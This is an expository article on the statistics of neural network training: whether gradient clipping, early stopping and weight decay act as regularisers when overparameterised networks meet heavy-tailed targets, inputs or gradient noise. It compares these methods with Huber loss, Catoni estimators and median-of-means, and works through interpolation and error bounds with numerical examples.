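# Gradient clipping, early stopping and weight decay as regularisers for overparameterised neural networks trained on heavy-tailed data

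## The question and the terms it needs

Gradient clipping, early stopping and weight decay are routine in neural network training. Clipping caps the size of each update, early stopping ends training before the network fully fits the data, and weight decay shrinks the network's weights slightly at every step. Practitioners often credit all three with regularisation, which means steering training away from solutions that fit the training data but fail on new data. It is less clear that they have this effect when a few values in the data are wildly wrong.

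A residual is the gap between an example's target value and the model's prediction. Suppose that, of 100 training examples, 99 have residuals of size 1 and one has a residual of size 1,000. Squared loss, the standard objective for predicting numbers, adds up to 1,000,099, and the large residual contributes over 99.9% of that. If the loss were the sum of the residual sizes, the large residual would still contribute about 91%.

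A rigid model can do little about this. Suppose all 100 residuals are positive and the only adjustment available is a constant added to every prediction. Minimising squared loss sets that constant to the mean residual, 10.99, which leaves the 99 good predictions off by about ten units and the bad one still off by 989. A network with enough weights can instead fit all 100 points exactly by bending sharply at the bad one. Whether that is better or worse depends on what the function does between the training points, which the training loss, now zero, does not measure.

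### Fitting every example

A model is overparameterised when it has enough free parameters to fit all its training examples exactly. In practice this usually means it has more parameters than examples (Lobanov and Koloskova, 2026, *Avoiding Bias in Clipped SGD for Overparameterized Models under Generalized Smoothness*). Interpolation means fitting the training examples with zero or almost zero error.

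Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can match any n targets on n distinct inputs of dimension d. With 100 examples and 10 input dimensions, 210 weights are enough. The proof projects the inputs onto a line, where they land at distinct points z₁ < z₂ < … < zₙ. It then places n hinge functions on the line, with one kink just before each point. Each hinge is zero up to its kink and rises steadily after it. Only the first hinge is active at z₁, only the first two at z₂, and so on, so one can solve for the hinge coefficients one after another, whatever the targets are. The network can match even a target of 1,000 with large enough coefficients.

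Ordinary training can fit a network to random labels. Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier with about 1.65 million weights on the 50,000 training images of the ten-class benchmark CIFAR10, after replacing every label with a random one. Training accuracy reached 100%, but test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing would give. When trained on the true labels, the same network reached 85.75% test accuracy without weight decay or random cropping, and 89.05% with both.

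These results make capacity hard to pin down. Capacity is how rich a set of functions a training procedure can reach. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) counts it in examples: how many it takes before good training performance carries over to new data. One standard measure, Rademacher complexity, records how well the best function in a class can match coin-flip labels. For a network that fits random labels the measure is close to its maximum, and the error bounds built on it are then useless. (Sharper bounds count only the functions close to the best one, a device that theorists call localisation.)

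*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still describes it as a puzzle that a learning algorithm without a simple model class generalises well, but Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks older theory explains this. Wilson argues that a very flexible model can generalise well as long as training favours the simpler functions among those that fit the data. For example, a 150th-order polynomial with heavier penalties on its higher-order terms fits a simple curve to simple data, even though it can also fit pure noise.

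The measure of "safe" is excess risk. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, define the risk L(f) of a predictor f as its expected loss on a new example, and the excess risk as L(f) minus the lowest risk any function could achieve. They also review cases where interpolation is harmless because the fitted function splits into a simple part that predicts well and a spiky part that fits the noise but adds little error on new data.

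With an error of 1,000, the width of the spike matters a great deal. If the simple part is right, a spike of height 1,000 over a fraction s of the inputs adds about 1,000,000 × s to the squared-loss risk, which is 10,000 for one input in a hundred and 0.1 for one in ten million. The best-known experiments on harmless overfitting do not test this, because they use class labels, where errors are bounded in size. For example, *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014), an early statement of the idea that optimisation itself regularises, reported no significant overfitting with five percent random labels.

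### The update rules

Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or one of its variants. At step t the algorithm draws one example or a small batch, computes the gradient gₜ of the loss on it, and moves the weights w a short way in the opposite direction:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here η is the learning rate. In a linear model with squared loss, gₜ is proportional to the residual times the input. The bad example's gradient is therefore 1,000 times as large as that of a good example whose input has the same length.

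Clipping replaces gₜ with a capped version:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\mathrm{clip}(g_t, c), \qquad \mathrm{clip}(g,c) = \min\{1,\ c/\|g\|\}\, g$$

Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient longer than a threshold c to length c, keeping its direction, and leaves shorter gradients unchanged. According to Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-$L^\alpha$ Noise, Strong Guarantees*, the technique began as a remedy for exploding gradients in recurrent networks and was later used to train the language models GPT-3 and LLaMA.

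Batch clipping, the usual practice, caps the average gradient, while per-sample clipping caps each gradient before averaging. If all 100 examples are in one batch and their gradients point the same way, with lengths equal to the residuals, batch clipping at c = 5 shrinks the average from 10.99 to 5. The bad example still supplies 91% of it. Per-sample clipping at the same c shrinks the bad example's gradient from 1,000 to 5, which lowers the average to 1.04 and the bad example's share to about 5%.

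Early stopping leaves the SGD rule alone and returns the weights from some step T before the training loss has reached its minimum. The usual choice of T is the step with the lowest error on held-out examples. Weight decay adds a shrinking factor, with a strength λ:

$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\, w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

An explicit regulariser is a penalty, constraint or robust loss in the training objective. Implicit regularisation is a preference for some solutions that comes from the training procedure. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) makes implicit regularisation testable by looking for a penalty R such that minimising the loss plus R would have produced the same weights as training did. At those weights, the gradient of R must cancel the remaining gradient of the loss. For gradient descent with early stopping, the method recovers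 a quadratic penalty on the weights, as earlier theory predicts.

Weight decay is a borderline case between explicit and implicit regularisation. Under plain SGD, shrinking the weights at each step is equivalent to adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, so Zhang and colleagues count it as explicit. Clipping changes the update but not the objective, so any regularising effect is implicit, even if the engineer chose clipping deliberately. Usage varies, and *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (2018) criticises the inconsistency and classifies techniques by their purpose instead. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation often helps in practice but is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for controlling generalization error".

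### Four things called heavy-tailed

*The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu, 2020) defines a distribution as heavy-tailed when the probability of values beyond x falls more slowly than any exponential. Some heavy-tailed distributions are fairly mild, such as the lognormal, which has finite moments of every order. The severe cases follow a power law, in which the probability of exceeding x shrinks like x^(−α). Here α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail.

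A variable X that exceeds x with probability x^(−1.5) for every x above 1 has a tail index of 1.5. Nekrasova and colleagues give the average of X^q as 1.5/(1.5 − q) for q below 1.5. The mean is therefore 3, the average of X^1.4 is 15, and the average of X^1.49 is 150. The average is infinite for every q of 1.5 or more, so the variance is infinite too. X exceeds 1,000 about once in 32,000 draws, whereas an exponential variable with the same mean exceeds it with probability around 10^(−145).

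Most theory in this area assumes a p-th moment condition, which requires the size of the noise, raised to the power p, to have a finite average for some p between 1 and 2. The variable X meets the condition at p = 1.4 and fails it at p = 1.5. The quantity treated as noise varies between results. *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?* (Fatkhullin, Hübler and Lan, 2025) applies the condition to the whole stochastic gradient in some theorems, and only to its deviation from the average gradient in others. The whole-gradient version is stricter because it also rules out an average gradient that grows without limit, as the gradient of a squared loss does on an unbounded region.

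The term "heavy-tailed" can refer to the targets, the inputs, the gradient noise or the trained weights. For a linear model with squared loss, the gradient on one example is x(xᵀw − y), which shows much of how these four are related.

Heavy-tailed targets can produce very large residuals, like the residual of 1,000. *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) calls least squares highly sensitive to outliers for this reason, and Fang, Li and Samorodnitsky (2023), in *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance*, raise the same problem for minimising any average loss that has infinite variance. Under squared loss, the target y enters the gradient directly, so a heavy tail in y makes the gradient heavy-tailed too. This need not happen under other losses. The Huber loss, for example, is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large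 ones, so its slope is bounded. If the inputs are also bounded, each example's gradient has a fixed maximum size, however heavy-tailed the targets are.

Infinite-variance targets also make the squared-loss risk infinite for every predictor with finite-variance outputs, so excess risk is undefined because it is infinity minus infinity. One alternative is to measure the distance between the fitted function and the true one, as does much of the work on heavy-tailed noise that *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites.

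Heavy-tailed inputs can give the gradient infinite variance even when the targets are not heavy-tailed, because the input x appears twice in the gradient, once in the residual and once multiplying it. If x has tail index 3, its variance is finite, but x² has tail index 1.5, so its variance is infinite. A Huber loss caps the residual but not the other factor of x.

Gradient noise is the difference between the gradient on a random example or batch and the average gradient. Tong, Ikeda and Kawasumi (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under $\beta$-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise*, address the objection that with a finite dataset and fixed weights, only finitely many gradients are possible, so the noise is bounded and all its moments are finite. In that case, a tail assumption is useful because it sets the scale of rare deviations. The variance can be infinite in models where every step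 draws a fresh example from a distribution. Fatkhullin and colleagues repeat a standard warning that there, if SGD starts at the exact minimum of w²/2 and takes one step with infinite-variance noise, the expected loss is already infinite. They regard the example as fairly artificial, and prove that plain SGD still attains the best possible average-case rate on convex problems over a bounded region. Whether gradient noise in real networks follows a power law is still disputed.

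Trained weights can be heavy-tailed even when the data is not. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues proved this for linear regression on Gaussian data, with each example used once. Each SGD step multiplies the current weights by a random matrix that depends on the batch. Most of these multiplications shrink the weights, but some enlarge them, and several enlargements in a row can make the weights very large. The weights therefore follow a distribution with a power-law tail, sometimes with infinite variance. A larger learning rate or a smaller batch makes the tail heavier. They also note that heavy-tailed inputs automatically produce heavy-tailed weights.

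Confusing these meanings can reverse a conclusion. *Statistical Inference for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites several studies in which heavy-tailed behaviour in training goes together with better generalisation. Those findings are not evidence that a target that is wrong by 1,000 is harmless.

### Capacity and influence

A regulariser may limit capacity, so that training cannot, or tends not to, reach functions that fit noise. Or it may limit influence, the amount by which one training example can change the fitted model. Christmann and Steinwart (2007), in *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization*, measure influence on a finite sample with the sensitivity curve, which is the change in an estimate when one example is added, multiplied by the new sample size. For example, adding the value 1,000 to 99 ones raises their mean by 9.99, for a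 score of 999. The mean's score grows without limit as the added value grows, while the median's score stays at zero.

Wilson's case for simplicity shows how the jobs separate. Under one of the bounds that Wilson relies on, the risk of a function h exceeds its training loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, by no more than

$$\Delta\,\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\big(\delta\, P(h)\big)}{2n}}$$

where P(h) is the prior weight given to h for its simplicity, n the number of training examples, and Δ the range of the loss. Simplicity enters through P(h) and extreme errors enter through Δ. Take a function so simple that P(h) = 1/2, with n = 100 and δ = 0.05. The square root is about 0.14. If the squared loss can reach 1,000,000, the bound allows a risk some 136,000 above the training loss. Wilson mentions adaptations to the unbounded losses of language models, but in the basic bound no amount of simplicity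 makes up for a large Δ.

The same distinction applies to the fitted weights when a model interpolates its data. Gradient descent on an overparameterised linear model, started from zero, ends at the exact fit with the smallest weights, so it does favour small solutions. But those weights are a linear function of the targets, so raising one target from 1,000 to 2,000 shifts them as much as raising it from 0 to 1,000 did, and the shift grows without limit as the target grows. Replacing squared loss with the robust Huber loss slows the fit to a bad target but does not prevent it. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that both losses have the same set of exact fits, and that gradient descent ends at the one nearest its starting point in both cases.

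Penalising the size of the function can limit how far one example moves the fit, but only with a suitable loss. Christmann and Steinwart studied kernel regression, a method that fits flexible functions under such a penalty. With a bounded kernel and a loss of bounded slope, such as Huber's, their results imply that replacing one of n examples moves the fitted function by at most an amount proportional to 1/(λn), where λ is the strength of the penalty. Squared loss with the same penalty has no such bound, because the target's pull grows with its residual. The bound for the Huber loss also disappears as λ goes to zero, which agrees with what Gunasekar and colleagues found for exact fits.

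In the reverse case, a method limits the influence of each example without reducing the network's capacity. One way to do this is to replace every target above 10 with 10 and every target below −10 with −10, and then interpolate. A target of 1,000 then has no more influence than a target of 10, but the network can still fit any pattern of random labels of size 1. Clipping, early stopping and weight decay each need to be tested for both how much they narrow the set of functions that training reaches and how much the one example in a hundred can still change the result.

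## What explicit robust losses and complexity penalties guarantee

Explicit robust losses and complexity penalties are the natural standard for judging clipping, early stopping and weight decay, because theorems bound how far one example can move the fit and how large the excess risk can be. But a network that fits every example violates several of the theorems' assumptions.

### Limiting the pull of one example

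The Huber loss of a residual x, with threshold τ, is

$$\ell_\tau(x) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 x^2 & \text{if } |x|\le\tau \\ \tau|x| - \tfrac12\tau^2 & \text{if } |x|>\tau \end{cases}$$

The slope of the Huber loss equals the residual up to τ and stays at τ beyond that, so no residual contributes a gradient larger than τ. Per-sample clipping limits gradients in much the same way. In the earlier example, we fit a single constant to 100 residuals, of which 99 have size 1 and one has size 1,000. Squared loss gives a constant of 10.99. Huber loss with τ = 5 gives 1.05, where the small gradients from the 99 balance the one gradient of 5. The constant would still be 1.05 if the largest residual were a million.

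The statistician Olivier Catoni proposed a replacement for the average that softens large values instead of capping them. In the version that Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi (2015), in *Empirical Risk Minimization for Heavy-Tailed Losses*, adopted, the estimated mean of X₁, …, Xₙ is the number μ that solves

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \phi\big(a(X_i-\mu)\big)=0, \qquad \phi(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\log\!\big(1+|x|+x^2/2\big)$$

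where a > 0 is a tuning parameter. Near zero φ(x) is almost equal to x, and far from zero it grows only logarithmically. With a = 0.1 the estimate for the 100 residuals is 1.86. Raising the bad one from a thousand to a million moves the estimate to 3.27, while the ordinary average jumps to about 10,001. Strictly speaking, one example's influence still has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that this rarely matters.

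Catoni proved that if the variance is at most v, and a is set accordingly, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(1/\delta)}{n\,\big(1-\tfrac{2}{n}\log(1/\delta)\big)}}$$

For v = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, this bound is 0.037. Chebyshev's inequality, the standard guarantee for an ordinary average when only finite variance is assumed, gives 0.22 at the same confidence. However, a depends on v and δ, so the user needs an upper bound on the variance in advance. Choosing a without using δ also works, but gives a looser bound of (1 + log(1/δ))√(v/n).

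Median-of-means doesn't need the variance bound. It splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. With ten blocks of ten, the block holding the bad residual averages 100.9 and the other nine average 1, so the median is 1. A single example can distort only one block's average. Brownlees and colleagues note that the number of blocks depends only on the desired confidence, and that the method still works when the variance is infinite, as long as some moment of order slightly above one is finite.

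### From a robust average to a robust fit

Ordinary training picks the function with the lowest average loss, which is a poor estimate of expected loss under heavy tails. Brownlees and colleagues instead compute Catoni's estimate of the expected loss for every candidate function and pick the function with the lowest estimate. The excess risk is then at most twice the largest estimation error over all the candidates. For N candidates, replacing log(1/δ) with log(N/δ) in Catoni's bound makes the bound hold for all of them at once. Infinite classes need a finer argument that groups similar functions together.

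For regression with absolute loss, their result holds if the functions have bounded outputs and the target has a finite second moment with a known bound. For large enough n, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, the excess risk is at most

$$12\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + C\log(2/\delta)\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\int_0^{\Delta}\!\sqrt{\log N(\epsilon)}\,d\epsilon + O\!\left(\tfrac1n\right)\right)$$

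Here v bounds the variance of the loss, C is a universal constant, Δ is the largest distance between two functions in the class, and N(ε) is the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the class. The first term accounts for the noise and the second for the capacity of the class. The classical theory gives a bound of the same form, but only for targets that are bounded or nearly so.

For squared loss, the theorem needs a stronger assumption, that the target has a finite fourth moment, because the variance of the loss involves the target's fourth power. The bound also contains the square root of a term proportional to 1/(nδ), so it is loose at very high confidence when n is modest.

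Brownlees and colleagues compared their Catoni estimator with least squares on simulated linear data with five correlated inputs and Pareto noise, which has a power-law tail. With 500 examples and a tail index of 2.01, the excess risk of least squares was about 3.2 times that of the Catoni estimator. At a tail index of 6.01, the two risks differed by about 2%. The Catoni estimator was never worse in the settings they tried. However, the theory doesn't cover the largest gains, because noise with tail index 2.01 has no finite fourth moment. With five parameters and at least 50 examples, neither method came close to interpolating the training data.

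Fang and colleagues extended the approach to losses with infinite variance. If the p-th moment of the loss is finite for some p between 1 and 2, the excess risk over a finite class shrinks like (log(1/δ)/n)^((p−1)/p). For p = 1.5 the exponent is 1/3, so cutting the excess risk tenfold takes a thousand times as much data, compared with a hundred times when the variance is finite. The moment condition applies to the loss, so for squared loss with p = 1.5 the residuals need a finite third moment. The result still doesn't cover squared loss when the targets have infinite variance.

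Fang and colleagues train networks this way by weighting each example's gradient by φ′(a(loss − estimated risk)), with the weights rescaled to sum to one. With a logarithmic φ, the weight of an example with a huge loss falls like one over the loss. The gradient of squared loss grows only like the square root of the loss, so the example's effect on the network's parameters eventually shrinks as its residual grows. With the Huber loss, that effect would stay constant for large residuals.

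Robust risk estimates do not limit a model that can interpolate. If a network fits every training example exactly, every loss is zero, and so are the average, Catoni's estimate and the median of means. A robust estimate therefore gives a network that has memorised a label off by 1,000 the same perfect score as the ordinary average does. The theorems of Brownlees and colleagues rule this out by requiring bounded outputs and a class of finite capacity.

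### Counting only the functions near the best one

The simplest capacity bounds are pessimistic because they count functions that training would never choose. Localisation removes these. It starts from the Rademacher complexity of a class F which, with random signs σᵢ of +1 or −1, is

$$\mathfrak{R}_n(F)=\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{f\in F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)$$

Consider linear functions with 100 weights, 10,000 examples, noise of variance one, and inputs whose coordinates are uncorrelated with variance one. The root-mean-square difference between two such functions is then the distance between their weight vectors. The functions within distance r of the best one form a ball, whose complexity is r times the typical length of the vector (1/n)Σσᵢxᵢ. Each of this vector's 100 coordinates has variance 1/10,000, so its length is about √(100/10,000) = 0.1, and the complexity is about 0.1r.

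Without localisation, one takes r to be the radius of the whole class, say 1, and gets an excess risk of order 0.1. But a function at distance r from the best one has an excess risk of r² under squared loss, and the noise can hide only about 0.1r of it. The function can therefore win on the training data only if r² is at most about 0.1r, which means r is at most 0.1. The excess risk is then of order r² = 0.01. (For least squares with Gaussian inputs, the exact expected value is 100/9,899.)

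The error rate is generally the smallest r at which the complexity of the ball of radius r is at most a constant times r², and the excess risk is of order r². The argument requires the expected loss to curve upwards around the best function. It also requires the fit to stay in a region where the complexity is small, and for a very flexible class the penalty is used to keep it there.

Chinot (2019), in *Robust learning and complexity dependent bounds for regularized problems*, showed how a penalty can do this when the noise has no finite moments. The squared loss of f minus that of the best function f* equals (f − f*)² + 2(f* − y)(f − f*), whose second term multiplies the noise by the difference between the functions. A loss with slope at most L, such as the Huber or absolute loss, avoids this product because changing the prediction from f*(x) to f(x) changes the loss by at most L|f(x) − f*(x)|,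 whatever the target y is.

The proof then uses a region around f* that limits both the distance from f* and the penalty of f − f*. If the minimiser were outside this region, the straight line from f* to the minimiser would cross the edge at some point f₀. Because the loss and the penalty are both convex, if the penalised training loss is higher at f₀ than at f*, it is higher still further along the line, so it suffices to check the edge. If f₀ is at the penalty limit, the penalty rises by more than noise can lower the training loss. If f₀ is at the distance limit, the curvature of the expected loss raises the loss by more than the penalty can fall. In both cases the penalised loss is higher at f₀ than at f*, so the minimiser cannot be outside the region. With the right penalty strength, the minimiser's distance from f* is therefore at most a constant times the fixed point, except with exponentially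 small probability.

One consequence is an error bound for kernel regression, which is flexible enough to interpolate. With absolute loss, a bounded kernel, a squared-norm penalty and Cauchy noise, which has no mean, the squared error shrinks like n^(−1/(1+q)), where q is between 0 and 1 and reflects how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues decay. This is probably the most relevant standard for the implicit methods, because the bound holds with high probability for a flexible model with extreme errors in the targets.

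Three of its conditions matter for networks. First, the class must be convex, but the functions that a network of fixed size can represent do not form a convex set. Second, the noise must have enough probability near zero. It must also be symmetric, or at least have median zero, for f* to be the true function. Third, the inputs must have light tails except in the bounded-kernel case, because a single extreme input can ruin the fit.

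Chinot relaxes the last condition by comparing functions through medians of block averages. Up to constants, the number of arbitrarily corrupted examples this version can tolerate is n times the squared error rate, or around 100 of the 10,000 in the linear example. Its empirical results are good, but Chinot says that how to compute it in practice is an open question.

### Deep networks and the cost of squared loss

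Fan, Gu and Zhou (2022), in *How do noise tails impact on deep ReLU networks?*, extended the comparison to deep ReLU networks, which are built from the hinge functions described earlier. The targets are a bounded true function plus noise with mean zero and a finite p-th moment. Here p is at least 2, so the variance is always finite, whereas the p-th moment condition used for gradient noise has p between 1 and 2. The paper caps the network's outputs but not its weights.

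The error has three parts. The first is the error in approximating the true function with a network of the chosen width and depth. The second is a bias of order τ^(−(p−1)) that the Huber loss introduces when the noise is asymmetric. The third comes from the noise and depends on ρ = width × depth / √n. It would be about ρ for noise with Gaussian-like tails, but for heavy-tailed noise it is ρ√τ under the Huber loss and ρ^(1−1/p) under squared loss. Lowering the threshold τ reduces the third part and increases the second. The two balance at τ = ρ^(−2/(2p−1)), where both equal ρ^(1−1/(2p−1)). For ρ = 0.1 and p = 2, leaving out constants and logarithms, the error from noise is 0.32 under squared loss and 0.22 under Huber loss with τ = 4.6.

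After also choosing the best network size, the root-mean-square error shrinks like n^(−e). The exponent e depends on p and on the smoothness of the true function relative to its intrinsic dimension. When that ratio is 1, the formulas of Fan and colleagues give these values:

| Finite moments p | e, least squares | e, adaptive Huber | e, least squares with Gaussian-like noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
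| 4 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

With a million examples and p = 2, this means errors of about 0.063, 0.032 and 0.010. "Adaptive" means τ grows with n. The probability of a large deviation falls exponentially for the Huber estimator but only polynomially for least squares.

Fan and colleagues proved matching lower bounds with a construction that shows how a flexible network can fit the wrong function. Suppose 10,000 examples have noise that is zero except for about 100 errors of +10 or −10. The true function is zero, and the network can produce values between −1 and 1. It can put a spike of height 1 at each of the 100 errors, which cuts half the squared residual there from 50 to 40.5 and lowers the total loss by 950. Predicting 0.32 everywhere else adds only about 500, so the resulting function has a lower training loss than the true one, even though it is wrong almost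 everywhere. Under the Huber loss with τ = 4.6, the spikes lower the loss by less than half as much, so they can offset only a smaller error elsewhere. The proof guarantees only that such a function is close to the minimum of the training loss, not exactly at it, a limitation that Fan and colleagues believe is an artefact of the proof.

A Huber fit with a fixed τ can be biased when the noise is asymmetric. Suppose the noise is +1,000 once in a thousand draws and about −1.001 otherwise, so that its mean is zero. Fitting a constant with τ = 5 produces an estimate of about −0.996, because the fit gives little weight to the rare large values that balance the rest. τ must therefore grow with the sample size when the noise is asymmetric. If the noise is symmetric, capping removes equal amounts from both sides and adds no bias. A fixed τ then reaches the Gaussian-like rate in the last column of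 the table, even if the noise has only a finite first moment.

Symmetry does not help least squares, because the noise in the lower bound is already symmetric. Capping the targets does not get the full benefit of symmetry either, because it can shift their centre. For example, targets with symmetric noise around a true value of 3 are no longer centred on 3 after being capped at −10 and 10.

Smoothness can partly replace a robust loss. Fan and colleagues cite a result that least squares over a class of smooth functions keeps the best possible convergence rate when the noise has enough finite moments, because smooth functions cannot form narrow spikes. They suggest that a network with a limited slope might do the same. It is not known whether such networks approximate well enough, and there are no efficient algorithms for the constrained problem.

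These results concern exact or nearly exact minimisers over networks of severely limited size, not networks trained by gradient descent. A network can take arbitrary values at roughly (width × depth)² points. With p = 2, the best network size for the Huber estimator makes this number of order n^(1/4), which for a million examples is about 32 before constants and logarithms. A network that could fit all million points would have ρ of about 1 or more, making the bound useless.

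### Fitting the noise exactly

Localisation helps little once a model interpolates. Kur and Rakhlin (2021), in *On the Minimal Error of Empirical Risk Minimization*, studied least squares over convex classes of bounded functions with Gaussian noise. They proved that if the error is much smaller than the squared complexity of the whole class, then a tiny ball around the true function must already be about as complex as the whole class. In the extreme case of an interpolating class, a function can be close to the truth on average and still have a narrow spike at every training point, so even a tiny ball can match any pattern of random signs. The usual bounds then fail, although the error itself may be small if the spikes are narrow enough.

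In *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) studied interpolators in a fixed number of dimensions that are nearly as smooth as possible, as measured by the size of their derivatives. Over a range of smoothness levels, the excess risk of every such interpolator stays above a positive constant however many training examples there are. This is because a constant share of the n training points are both noisy and reasonably far from their neighbours. Around each of these points, smoothness keeps the function wrong over a region that holds about 1/n of the inputs. There are of order n such points, so their total contribution to the excess risk does not shrink to zero as n grows.

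The theorem assumes labels with Gaussian-like tails, so interpolation can be harmful even without extreme errors. By the same geometry, if one of 100 examples had an error of 1,000, interpolation would leave a spike over about a hundredth of the inputs and add about 10,000 to the squared-loss risk.

High-dimensional linear regression gives the same figure. Chinot and Lerasle (2020), in *On the robustness of the minimum $\ell_2$ interpolator*, analysed the exact fit with the smallest weights, which is where gradient descent from zero ends up. They assumed Gaussian inputs with enough low-variance directions, and nothing at all about the noise ξ. With probability exponentially close to 1, the squared prediction error is at most a constant times the larger of two terms:

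$$\frac{\|\beta^*\|^2\, r_{cn}(\Sigma)}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\|\xi\|^2}{n}$$

In the first, β* is the true weight vector and r_cn(Σ) is the sum of the input covariance's eigenvalues from position cn onwards, for a constant c. The second is the average squared noise. It appears because the model interpolates, so the fitted function differs from the true one by exactly the noise at the training points. The proof shows that the error on new inputs is not much worse than this average.

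The "robustness" in the title therefore means that the bound holds for any noise, but the error itself may still be huge. If 99 noise values have size 1 and one has size 1,000, the second term is about 10,001. Chinot and Lerasle also proved a lower bound of the same order when the noise is large and independent of the inputs, for example when the number of parameters is proportional to n.

Heavier tails make this worse. If the noise has a tail index of 1.5, its square has a tail index of 0.75, so the sum of n squares grows like n^(4/3) and their average like n^(1/3). A thousand times as much data then makes the error about ten times as large. Under Cauchy noise, which Chinot's penalised estimators can handle, this average grows in proportion to n.

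*On the robustness of minimum norm interpolators and regularized empirical risk minimizers* (2020) supports the same conclusion by comparing minimum-norm interpolators with penalised estimators. Without noise, the interpolator matches the known rate for an optimally tuned penalised estimator, and sometimes beats it. With noise, its bounds are weaker than those for penalised estimators. But the stronger bounds require independent, mean-zero noise with more than two finite moments, while the interpolator's bounds hold even when an adversary chooses the errors.

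The kind of simplicity also matters. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) proves that interpolators chosen for sparsity, such as the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, overfit pure noise. A model with low average error can still let a single example strongly influence the fitted function. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) explains that one example can have great leverage over a direction in which the inputs barely vary. Replacing that example changes the fitted function noticeably, but mostly where new inputs seldom fall.

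### When the inputs have heavy tails

Robust losses limit the residual's effect on the gradient, but extreme inputs also affect the gradient directly. Simulations in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) suggest that harmless interpolation depends on the inputs having finite variance. Test error fell towards the label noise rate when the inputs had 2.1, 2.4 or 3 finite moments. With 1.8 or 1.9 finite moments, the classifiers failed to generalise well, even without label noise.

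Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Risk Minimization on Entry-Wise I.I.D. Heavy-Tailed Data*, analysed penalised linear regression when every input entry is independent with tail index α below 2. The label noise is light-tailed, and the numbers of examples and parameters grow together at a fixed ratio κ. With Gaussian inputs, each example has a vanishing effect on any single weight, so all the weights are estimated under the same statistical conditions. With heavy-tailed inputs, a few extreme entries keep a finite effect however large the problem becomes. These extremes differ from weight to weight, so some weights end up far less accurate than others in the same model. The calculation uses the replica method, a heuristic technique from statistical physics, and simulations with the Huber loss matched it closely.

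As the number of examples per parameter, κ, grows, the typical prediction error falls like κ^(−1/α), which is faster than the κ^(−1/2) of Gaussian inputs. The probability of an error above a fixed large size falls only like κ^(−1), whereas with Gaussian inputs it falls exponentially. For α = 1.5, a hundred times as many examples per parameter reduces the typical error by a factor of about 22 and the probability of a large error by a factor of 100. Large errors become rare slowly because an extreme entry in a new input multiplies any remaining error in the corresponding weight. The prediction error therefore has the same tail index as the inputs and infinite variance. Takanami and colleagues obtain these rates for both the Huber loss and squared loss.

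## Gradient clipping as a change of the loss function

A Huber loss limits how much the residual contributes to a gradient, but an extreme input can still make the gradient huge. Clipping limits the length of the whole gradient. For a linear model trained on one example at a time, clipping is the same as using a Huber loss whose threshold depends on the input.

### The equivalence for linear models

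Take a linear model with residual r = wᵀx − y and squared loss r²/2. The gradient on one example is r x, which has length |r|‖x‖. Clipping at c changes nothing as long as |r| is at most c/‖x‖. Beyond that, clipping replaces the gradient with

$$c\,\frac{r\,x}{|r|\,\|x\|} \;=\; \frac{c}{\|x\|}\,\mathrm{sign}(r)\,x$$

This is also the gradient of (c/‖x‖)|r|, a loss that grows linearly with the residual. Joining the quadratic and linear pieces gives the Huber loss with threshold τ = c/‖x‖. Clipped SGD on squared loss therefore takes the same steps as unclipped SGD on this Huber loss.

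Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?*, proved that for linear classifiers, clipping the gradient is equivalent to changing the loss. The label y is +1 or −1, and the margin m = y wᵀx is positive when the classifier is right. The loss is a decreasing function φ(m), such as the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)). The gradient is φ′(m) y x, so clipping its norm at c makes the loss linear wherever φ is steeper than c/‖x‖.

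Dividing by ‖x‖ makes a large difference for extreme inputs. Suppose we fit a line through the origin, y = wx, to 99 examples at x = 1, y = 1 and one bad example at x = 100, y = 0. Squared loss gives w ≈ 0.01, because the bad example's gradient is 100² × w. The Huber loss with τ = 5 gives the same answer, because the bad example's residual at w = 0.01 is only about 1, too small for the cap to apply. Per-sample clipping at c = 5 gives w ≈ 0.95, because it limits the bad example's gradient to a magnitude of 5, while the other 99 examples have a combined gradient of magnitude 99(1 − w).

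The point at x = 100 is a high-leverage outlier, and Menon and colleagues note that the Huber loss is known to be vulnerable to such points. Clipping does better here, but when an extreme input is correct, it discards most of the information the example provides about the slope. With equal noise in the targets, an example at x = 100 determines the slope a hundred times more precisely than one at x = 1.

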